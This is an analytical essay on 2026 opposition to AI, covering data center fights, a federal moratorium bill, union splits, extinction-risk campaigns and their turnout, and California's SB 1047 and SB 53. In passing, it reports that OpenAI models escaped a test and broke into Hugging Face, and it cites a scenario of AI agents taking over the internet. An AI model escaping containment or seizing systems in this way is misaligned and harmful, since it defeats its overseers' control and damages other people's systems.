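Residents usually know whom to blame and what to ask for. They can name the developer and the council members who can stop a project with one vote. They also object to tax breaks and, where officials have signed nondisclosure agreements, to the secrecy about a project's terms. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans saw the people closing their schools give billions to data centers. His account is a complete injustice frame that people can accept without having an opinion about AI.

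The harm is also local, even where it has not happened yet. Independence County, Arkansas, paused data center construction through 2031 because of its limited water supply, although it had no specific project to consider. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause after developers approached neighboring communities. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists several more places that acted before anyone had proposed a data center there. Like the screenwriters in 2023, these communities acted on a forecast, but they could check theirs against what was happening in nearby towns.

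The Hollywood writers' union was decades old when AI became its concern, but many of the groups opposing data centers are new. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traces the fight partly to Black environmental organizers who had been campaigning for years. But the number of groups grew from 142 to more than 800 in about a year, which is hard to explain if people need a union or a trade body before they can act.

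Residents could oppose data centers through local government, which holds scheduled meetings with set agendas where they have a right to speak. Its officials also want to stay in office. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port authority officials during a fight over a data center.

Suppose a data center would cost each nearby household $10,000 in higher bills and lost property value, and that 100 speakers at a hearing raise the chance of refusal by 20 percentage points. Each speaker adds 0.2 points, which is worth $20 to her own household, for one evening of her time. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones for the union member and the worried stranger, but the resident does far better than either of them, mainly because 100 people share the work instead of 10,000 or more. Voting on a ballot measure takes even less effort, since most people who voted on data centers in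 November would have voted in the midterms anyway.

Residents have real but narrow power over data centers. A town can refuse to rezone a farm, but it cannot stop the company from building in another state. Planning boards also do not consider whether superintelligence should be developed.

### Do people oppose AI or a building?

Residents' public comments are mostly about the data center itself. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that about 90% of public comments on data centers at hundreds of local government meetings were negative, mostly because of water and power. Data Center Watch's first report also found that opponents' motives were largely local, including property values and green space. This fits the British trial in which environmental harm was the strongest argument against AI.

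A planning hearing is a poor place to find out what people think of AI. The board decides how people may use land, so it can act on evidence about traffic or noise but can do very little about somebody's fear of losing her job. A sensible speaker will talk about traffic and noise even if she came because of AI. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) lists the threat to jobs beside power bills, land and water as reasons for the opposition, and Labor Notes mentions fear of mass layoffs. Neither gives the share of opponents who hold each view.

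Two other pieces of evidence suggest that the opposition is partly about AI. More than 500,000 people signed a Change.org petition against a single proposed project in Tennessee, and many of them probably lived too far away to be affected by its noise. Opposition in Politico's poll also nearly doubled in ten months, although data centers already needed water and power in January. People may have only just learned about those demands, or they may have come to dislike AI. A pollster could test the two explanations by asking half of a sample about a data center for AI and the other half about an equally large one for bank records and streaming video.

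What a developer can offer depends on whether people object only to the building. Those who do might accept quieter equipment and a promise to pay for grid upgrades, or might be content to see the data center built in the next county. In Maryland, a company that wanted to build a data center on 2,100 acres promised $110 million for local schools and amenities, but activists kept up the pressure and local politicians shelved the plan. The offer evidently wasn't enough, though a larger or earlier one might have been.

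Blocking a data center in one town may not slow AI down much, because the project may be built in another. In May 2026, after a record quarter for blocked and delayed projects, the ratings agency Moody's raised its forecast of capital spending by the six largest American data center operators, Fortune reported.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a federal bill that would stop data center construction nationwide. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called the bill a reasonable pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors.

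Under the Senate text, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data center until Congress had passed laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they do not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the gains from AI, with policies to prevent it from displacing them;
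- new data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they create union jobs;
- affected communities can approve or reject each data center.

The bill covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale and many other sites above 20 megawatts. It would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder for companies to move the work abroad.

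This is a literal case of frame bridging, because the data center that raises a resident's power bill may also train the model that a catastrophic-risk advocate fears. The resident and the advocate can both want construction to stop, for different reasons. In *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), Ocasio-Cortez moves from electric bills to "existential harm" within a few sentences.

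Nearly all of the bill's findings are warnings about jobs, surveillance or catastrophe, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe us out. Only one, about a data center Meta is building in Louisiana, deals with electricity. Many of the warnings come from technology executives such as Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, and conservatives in Engagious's focus groups were not persuaded by that kind of evidence. A resident whose town has already banned data centers also has little reason to wait for Congress to decide how AI companies should share their wealth.

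Advocates worried about catastrophic risk would get less from the bill than its findings suggest. The halt would limit how fast computing power grows, which could buy time, but the bill does not limit what models companies may train in the data centers they already have. The federal review would apply before a product's release, so it might not cover a dangerous model that a company used only internally.

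Daly, an Associated Press reporter, judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. But by December 2026, five states had suspended approvals of new data centers and about 700 cities and counties had adopted bans or pauses, according to Labor Notes.

### Why construction unions object

A moratorium would take work from the people who build data centers. Union officials told Spotlight PA (2026) that these projects provide at least 40% of the hours worked by members of the building trades council in Columbus, Ohio, and at least half of those worked by an electricians' local in the Washington, D.C., area. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a federation of 14 trades, reported record membership in 2025.

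AI companies have courted these unions. NABTU signed deals in 2026 with Meta, BlackRock and OpenAI to fund apprenticeships and increase union hiring. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that electricians' and plumbers' unions also joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in a partnership to fight moratoriums. Union officers encourage members to attend county hearings in their work clothes. Attending is as easy for members as it is for residents, and a member who expects months of work from the project has a larger personal stake than most neighbors.

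Union opposition also helped defeat state bills to regulate data centers in Illinois and Pennsylvania, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*.

Don Slaiman, an official of the Washington-area electricians' local, argued in *The New York Times* that if unions reflexively say no, the jobs will move to states where unions are weaker. This is a good argument against a ban in one state, but not against a national moratorium, which would leave no state for the jobs to move to. Electricians could still reasonably oppose a national moratorium, because it would stop the work they have now, and the bill offers union jobs only after Congress has passed several difficult laws.

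Members of nine union locals told Labor Notes about poor conditions and a loss of worker power on data center projects. Many also worried that data centers would raise their own utility bills or make their unions unpopular with local residents. One steward described 58-hour weeks at an Amazon site. An apprentice complained that there were almost no fully trained electricians to learn from. Two of the members used pseudonyms because their officers did not want them to criticize the projects publicly.

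By contrast, national leaders of unions for office workers, flight attendants and nurses have called for limits on data centers, mostly because they expect employers to use AI for surveillance, automation and union-busting. About half a dozen leaders from AFL-CIO unions stood with Sanders in April when he called for the moratorium, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*. The professors' union, AAUP, also supports the moratorium and rejects the idea that workers must choose between union jobs and democratic control of technology. For now, though, many construction workers do face that choice. Labor campaigns can support or oppose a data center because the same investment that threatens call center workers' jobs pays electricians' wages.

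The building trades accept some conditions on construction. In January 2026, NABTU (2026) praised Senator Chris Van Hollen's Power for the People Act for protecting the workers who build data centers and called for projects that reflect community input. Residents who mainly worry about their bills could probably agree with the unions on a law that let construction continue on stricter terms. Such a law would not be acceptable to residents who oppose any construction or to people who fear the AI that companies will train there.

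## Campaigns to prevent human extinction and the warnings of September 2026

Unlike most opposition to data centers, the campaign to prevent human extinction had no physical site to gather at, and it began with open letters from experts. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and eventually more than 30,000 other people signed. No lab paused, and Musk founded his own AI company that year.

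Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement did not assign blame or propose a particular remedy, which is probably why the companies' leaders could sign.

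The Future of Life Institute's next major statement, in October 2025, was much harder for the companies to accept. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The early signatories included Hinton, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, but none of the leading AI companies' chief executives. Over 100,000 people later added their names, more than the 13,500 who had signed the artists' statement about training data in October 2024. But the petition against a single proposed project in Tennessee drew five times as many signatures as the superintelligence statement.

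### From letters to protests

PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until their developers can show the systems are safe. Its British branch held its first protest that year outside Google DeepMind's London office. According to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), two people came: the organizer, Alistair Stewart, and Joseph Miller, who now directs the branch. In February 2026 PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched through King's Cross, where OpenAI, Google and Meta have offices. Press reports put the crowd at about 300.

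Stop AI, founded in the San Francisco area in 2024, is smaller and more confrontational. Its members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices until police arrested them, hoping to use the criminal trial to put the danger of extinction before a jury. An author can get into court by showing that a company copied her book, but these activists had to be arrested first. In November 2025 an investigator for their public defender walked on stage at a San Francisco theater and handed Sam Altman a subpoena. Confrontational tactics can hurt a small group's reputation. That same month, Stop AI broke with one of its founders, who by its account had renounced nonviolence.

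The organizations behind the letters have had less trouble finding money than people. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time. This fits the exception to Olson's free rider problem in which a few people care enough to pay for everyone. The protest groups have had far smaller budgets and rely heavily on volunteers. A rich donor can pay for research, advertising and lobbyists, but a campaign still has to recruit members who will turn out to protest.

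### Why the campaign is hard to join

Catastrophic-risk advocates can name the companies they blame, but many people inside those companies agree with the warning and explain their own conduct by pointing at their rivals. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls this a trap because everyone seems to believe the risk is real, but nobody thinks they can stop alone without handing the lead to whoever worries least. If that is right, the culprit is a race, the kind of abstract cause that few of the protesters in Ketelaars's study repeated.

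The remedy is also remote from the people who would have to demand it, because it requires nothing of them and gives them little to do. Miller told Foot that PauseAI's request is easier than what climate campaigners want, because nobody has to stop using energy. A few companies just have to refrain from building the next generation of AI. He has a point, since only a handful of companies can build such systems. But those companies operate in at least two rival countries, and a British minister cannot stop a company in California or Beijing.

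Extinction would harm everyone, but it has not happened, so the campaign to prevent it has no victims to speak for it, such as a widow, a laid-off worker or a novelist whose work was stolen. Its supporters also have no contract that expires on a known date and no planning board that has to hear them.

The campaign's short history is a weaker explanation for its small size, since many groups that fight data centers are younger than PauseAI.

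Among people who fear extinction, employees of AI companies can apply pressure through their workplace. They are hard to replace, they know what their employers are doing, and reporters listen when they resign. The organizers of the March 2026 protest in San Francisco kept their request moderate with these employees in mind. The events of September supported that judgment more strongly than expected.

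### Persuading legislators without a crowd

ControlAI, a London nonprofit led by Andrea Miotti, put much of its effort into meetings with legislators. By May 2025 its staff had briefed more than 70 members of the British Parliament and of the legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. By December more than 100 had endorsed its statement, which cites the risk of extinction and calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI also had some success with legislators. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed its letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise about safety.

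Extinction was the weakest argument with ordinary adults in the British message trial, but its success in Westminster suggests that its appeal depends partly on the audience. People who hear that AI may kill everyone, and have no idea what to do about it, may well change the subject. A legislator can respond by asking a question in Parliament, signing a statement or proposing an amendment. Legislators also hear the warning from someone who is there to answer their questions, which works better than reading a slogan on a placard.

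This result should be read with caution because legislators who agree to a meeting about AI are likely to be more interested in it than those who don't. ControlAI did not try a different argument on half of them for comparison, so a briefing about jobs or children might have persuaded just as many. Signing also commits a politician to very little. Parliament has more than 1,400 members across its two houses, so even 100 supporters are a small minority, and they have not produced a law. In 2026 a joint committee of both houses was still asking the government to pass an AI act and create an independent regulator, according to *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a report by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı.

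ControlAI's campaign still shows that a frame can persuade people in power before it has a mass following. Warnings of extinction spread similarly in September 2026, starting with a few well-placed people and then reaching others.

### Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei

By September 2026, AI leaders had been talking about a slowdown for months. Anthropic raised the idea in early June, and in late July Altman said developers might have to slow down voluntarily, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*, which draws on agency reports. The news that OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face had made the danger easier to picture.

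On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake, and he objected to private companies making such a decision on their own.

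*An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), a personal newsletter, reports that the post had 104 million views within about a day. A view on X may be someone scrolling past, and one person can account for several, but very few campaign messages reach an audience close to that size.

Coxon had supplied what the extinction frame usually lacks. He accused two companies by name of knowingly doing wrong and identified "us" as the victims. He had also helped build the technology, so he could speak as a witness.

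Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), then publicly agreed with him. He wrote that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to find one. CBS News put the estimate in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

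The estimate changed slightly as news outlets repeated it. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Hubinger had also said the risk from current models was low, but many headlines omitted this. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", while Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years. Foot's article combined the two into a 10 per cent chance by the end of the decade, a much shorter deadline than Hubinger's. Hubinger's estimate was also a personal judgment, which nobody can check the way a town can check a forecast of its power bills.

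On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay on his website. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly that summer and that capabilities should grow slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour and Altman agreed at lunchtime. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay's direction correct and said the details needed working through. Berkowitz presents Musk's support as a shock, saying he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter.

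Amodei asked for much less than PauseAI does. "Progress will still seem fast," he said. His worst near-term example was a swarm of AI agents that could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a disaster but far short of extinction. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the access that employees have, with offices, badges and laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help slow the automation of AI development.

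Amodei also set out what rival governments might agree to, in order of difficulty. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the steps:

- a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
- tests of AI models before release, possibly through a global standards body;
- a "speed limit" on AI that can build better versions of itself.

He compared the last of these to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. But Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies were ahead of China, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them.

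### What happened to the blame

Coxon accused the companies on Tuesday, and by Saturday night their leaders agreed that something had to change. Their agreement gave the warning more credibility than any campaigner could have, but it also made it less clear who was to blame. If Amodei, Altman and Musk all want to slow down, people angry about the race may not know whom to protest against.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, tries to turn opposition back toward the companies. He agrees with Amodei that a race driven by commercial incentives makes harm more likely. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market, and he asks why anyone should let the industry police itself. His argument doesn't depend on the chance of extinction, so it would appeal to people on the left who think the companies exaggerate.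 Cheng (2026), in *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask*, reaches a similar conclusion. He welcomes the warnings but thinks they distract from the lack of oversight of the companies that build AI models.

Critics on the right had a different suspicion, that the appeal was insincere. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the appeal had been a bid for "regulatory capture" (rules written to suit the companies) or an election-season trick. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, dismissed the protests that followed as manufactured. The suspicion has some basis, since a large company can often bear the cost of safety rules better than a small one. But it doesn't explain Coxon very well, because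 he gave up his job and attacked his employer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei objected to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the risk depends on choices by the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. This message is more hopeful than a bare estimate of 10%, and it should help with the kind of powerlessness that Benford found among nuclear protesters. The essay proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic had already done voluntarily. Readers who wanted to act themselves could mostly conclude that they should support a law.

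### How politicians reacted

American politicians had begun to react before Amodei's essay appeared. Members of Congress were begging the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, to keep the House in session and do something about AI. Berkowitz reported that, with the midterm elections 51 days away, they had suddenly realized they could gain politically by cracking down. Senator Bernie Sanders had already called for a ban on the most advanced AI. On September 16, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime.

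President Trump was unmoved by the warnings, telling reporters on September 13 that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that wouldn't happen. He conceded that the government could put up guardrails but said he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". Since August, his administration had run a voluntary security review of advanced models before their release, though its terms were unclear.

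Four days after Amodei's essay, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the industry had divided over whether to coordinate a slowdown.

The British government was more receptive. On September 15 Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told the annual congress of the country's trade unions that ministers needed to "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of developing AI. She said the government was ready to work with international partners, which is vague but suits a problem that Britain can't solve alone.

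In late November, when Meta's AI chief announced that superintelligence was arriving, a congresswoman asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to issue warnings before Congress regulated the industry (Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026)).

### Did people act on their fear?

PauseAI protested at the gates of Downing Street, the prime minister's official residence, a week after Coxon resigned. The title of IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) suggests that the protesters used the new warnings directly. Miller told Foot that everything had changed in a week and that huge numbers of people were joining for the first time. Foot reported that "tens of thousands" had signed up in recent days.

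If that number is right, more people joined PauseAI in two weeks than had probably attended all its protests combined. But "signed up" may only mean entering an email address, and the number appears to come from the campaign.

Turnout is a better test because attending a protest takes more effort. For the protests after Coxon's resignation, the table's September figure comes from Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026), and the October figure comes from KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026) reports about 1,000 people on November 21, while Anadolu Ajansı reports only "hundreds". The December figure also comes from Mills.

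| Date in 2026 | Protest | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, February 28 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug, London | About 300 |
| Saturday, March 21 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About 200 |
| Thursday, September 17 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About two dozen |
| Tuesday, October 20 | Irreplaceable, San Francisco | About two dozen |
| Saturday, November 21 | PauseAI, London | Hundreds, or about 1,000 |
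| Saturday, December 5 | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, London | Hundreds |

Turnout at San Francisco protests fell from 200 in March to about two dozen at a rally against the AI race on September 17, nine days after Coxon's post, but the drop is weak evidence of how the warnings affected people in the city. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters there, and Eastman, who is hostile to the protesters, called the group that marched on the two companies the day after the rally "small but vocal". The rally took place outside a software company's conference on a Thursday morning, when people with jobs find it hard to protest however frightened they are. The March protest was on a Saturday and had been planned well ahead, and nobody held a Saturday protest on that scale in San Francisco that autumn.

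London is a fairer comparison because PauseAI marched there on a Saturday both before and after the warnings. If the higher count for November is right, the crowd roughly tripled. It grew even though Pull the Plug, which helped organize the February march, was preparing a separate one for December. PauseAI called the November rally its largest to date, and one placard there described extinction by AI as the stupidest way to die.

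The December march allows a second comparison, between ways of framing opposition to AI. Pull the Plug's invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists copyright theft, misinformation, surveillance, pressure on public services and environmental damage. It does not mention extinction, although the climate group Extinction Rebellion helped organize the march. People signing up could join a bloc for trade unionists, students or climate campaigners, among others. This march and PauseAI's both went from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, two weeks apart. Pull the Plug's march against present harms drew hundreds of people, no more than PauseAI's and perhaps fewer.

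That result counts against the idea that artistic, economic and environmental grievances always bring out more people than extinction does. It is only one pair of marches, and "hundreds" could mean 200 or 900. Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug are also protest groups, not unions, so they had no existing workforce to bring. Still, when neither side had a contract to bargain over or a permit to block, present harms had no obvious advantage in turnout.

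The October 20 protest was the widest, with rallies in 50 American cities and college campuses. Its organizer, Irreplaceable, is an example of how fear of AI might spread beyond people already worried about extinction. Climate activists founded it in August, before Coxon resigned, together with leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions, to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and push for federal legislation. The San Francisco protesters demanded a freeze on AI development, and an organizer from Stop the AI Race spoke to them, but their signs read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Nobody has published a full count of attendance. If every rally was the size of San Francisco's, about 1,200 people took part nationwide, though a campus rally could easily have been much larger or smaller.

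The response was stronger among people inside the industry. A thousand employees signed the petition for a slower pace, matching the higher estimate of PauseAI's November crowd, and their employers find them much harder to ignore than protesters. Signing was also safer because Amodei signed too.

There is much less evidence about donations and calls to legislators. Members of Congress clearly felt some pressure, but they read the same headlines as everyone else and were facing an election, so their alarm doesn't prove that constituents were calling. Monthly counts of the messages a few congressional offices received about AI before and after September 8 would help settle the matter. So would PauseAI's and ControlAI's monthly totals of new donors, especially if they showed how many were still giving in December.

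### A mass worry and a small cause

By early December 2026, most Americans told pollsters they were worried about human extinction from AI, but this worry had not produced a mass movement. PauseAI's largest march drew at most about 1,000 people in a city of about nine million. If PauseAI did gain tens of thousands of supporters in September, no more than about one in twenty of them came to that march.

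Fear of extinction can draw large crowds. On June 12, 1982, between 700,000 and a million people gathered in New York to protest against nuclear weapons. Like the campaigners who warn of extinction from AI, they feared a future catastrophe that would kill nearly everyone, and their remedy, a freeze on building and deploying the weapons, also required rival powers to agree. So none of these features is enough to keep a movement small.

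The nuclear freeze campaign had advantages that PauseAI lacks. Nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, so the campaign didn't have to convince anyone that they worked. Churches and older peace groups could call on their members. The campaign also gave people a way to act locally. In March 1982, more than 150 town meetings in Vermont voted for a freeze, although the towns had no authority over missiles. People could support a treaty by spending an evening at a local meeting, much as residents now do to oppose a data center.

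AI campaigners could copy that tactic. The ballot measures of November 2026 show that many towns are willing to vote on data centers, if not yet on superintelligence. The campaigners may also need more time. Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, wrote the freeze campaign's founding proposal in 1980, two years before the New York march. In early December 2026, less than three months had passed since Coxon's resignation.

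## Joint campaigns over state AI laws, 2024 and 2025

In 2024, campaigners against catastrophic AI risk got SB 1047, a bill to prevent AI disasters, through both houses of California's legislature without any large marches. Hollywood actors were among the bill's best-known supporters, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025, artists and safety groups took the same side again, opposing a plan in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate rejected the plan 99 to 1.

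### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. One of its three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction the year before. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that required more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage, or a disaster of similar size caused by an AI system acting with little human supervision.

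A developer would have had duties at each stage of a model's life:

- Before training, it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down completely, and publish a safety plan with any secrets removed.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so.
- Afterward, it had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

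SB 1047 would have let developers choose their own safeguards, but they could have been liable if they neglected them and a disaster followed. None of these duties concerned jobs, copyright or fake videos, so an actor could not have used the bill against someone who copied their face.

### Why actors backed a bill about bioweapons

SB 1047 was the first AI bill SAG-AFTRA had backed that did not directly concern its own industry, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*. The union was following 18 other AI bills in 2024, mostly about digital replicas, deepfakes and copyright. Its letter to Newsom, which appeared in The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024), described SB 1047's safeguards against cyberattacks and bioweapons. It then cited harms the union's members had already suffered, including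 deepfake pornography and the theft of their likenesses. This is an example of frame bridging, in which performers' experience of unregulated AI gives them a reason to want rules for more dangerous systems too.

Some of the bill's supporters were not convinced by the extinction argument. The comedian Adam Conover said in a video that much of the talk about a robot uprising was "fluff and BS and marketing", but that the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks. The president of the National Organization for Women, which also wrote to Newsom, saw the bill as part of a larger effort to hold big tech companies accountable. Sabatier would call the likelihood of catastrophe a core belief, and Conover plainly disagreed about it with the Center for AI Safety. They could still support the same bill because it called for companies to check for disasters, and supporters did not have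 to agree on how likely those were.

On September 24, 2024, more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainment figures published an open letter asking Newsom to sign SB 1047. They wrote that the bill was "about protecting everyone", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024). Unlike many appeals on behalf of everyone, the letter identified an opponent, "a few Silicon Valley giants".

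It also reminded Newsom that he owed some of the signatories a favor. Several had supported him in the 2021 recall election, and the director J.J. Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. Few AI safety researchers have that kind of access to a governor.

Fewer people acted than one might expect from the famous names involved. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, counted over 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September and over 7,000 petition signatures (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Even if every caller had belonged to SAG-AFTRA, which had asked its 160,000 members for support, only about one member in 40 would have called.

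### The opposition and the veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote letters against the bill. The investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned hard to defeat it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Opponents warned that AI companies would leave the state, that China would catch up, and that developers would stop giving away models for others to build on. Wiener answered the first point by noting that the bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. Anthropic, which had won amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

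In a joint letter, the technology trade group NetChoice and others (2024) made the more basic objection that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Regulating misuse is sensible for most software, but it works less well when the misuse is making a biological weapon, because punishing the person responsible would come too late for the victims.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29 (Newsom, 2024). He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could therefore give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in risky settings. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

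Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He had a point, because one objection calls for a looser law and the other for a wider one. But experts whom Newsom appointed after the veto later gave some support to the case for a wider law, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build an influential and potentially risky model. The demand for evidence is harder to satisfy. Tests can show that a model is becoming more dangerous, but only an actual catastrophe would conclusively prove that one can happen, and Newsom himself wrote that California could not wait for one.

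He had probably said more about his reasons at a technology conference earlier that month. He talked about preserving California's dominance in AI, asked which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and said, "I can't solve for everything."

### The bills that performers won

Twelve days before the veto, Newsom signed two bills on digital replicas at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles. AB 2602 requires a performer's informed consent before anyone uses a replica of them, and AB 1836 protects the voices and likenesses of dead performers. SAG-AFTRA had made both bills a legislative priority. AB 2602 passed the state senate by 37 votes to 1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024).

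These outcomes could suggest that narrow demands win and broad ones lose. The replica bills addressed a harm lawmakers could already see and helped a specific group who would remember who had signed them. SB 1047 would have protected everyone from something that had not happened. In his veto message, Newsom contrasted it with more than a dozen bills he had just signed on "specific, known risks".

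But the Teamsters' bill on driverless trucks was narrow too, and Newsom vetoed it twice. The difference may be which companies the bills burdened. The truck bill threatened the business of companies developing driverless trucks, and SB 1047 put duties on the companies building the largest models. The replica bills mostly affected film and television producers, so Newsom could give the actors what they wanted without upsetting the AI industry. The Motion Picture Association opposed the replica bills, as KFI AM 640's *Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Hollywood Actors from AI* (2024) reported, but the studios it represents had already accepted a consent rule to end the 2023 strike.

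A narrow win can also make the broad demand easier to refuse. An anonymous source in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that some of them felt Newsom had "played them". They suspected that he had signed the replica bills with fanfare to make people think he had dealt with AI. Others still trusted him to sign SB 1047, which he vetoed five days after their letter.

### What SB 53 kept

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which followed the recommendations of Newsom's expert group. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the two bills, using the text of SB 1047 and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

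| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models take more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Those whose models take more than 10^26 operations, with stricter duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must meet a legal duty of reasonable care and include a full shutdown | Large developers must publish a plan and follow it, but they choose what it contains |
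| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
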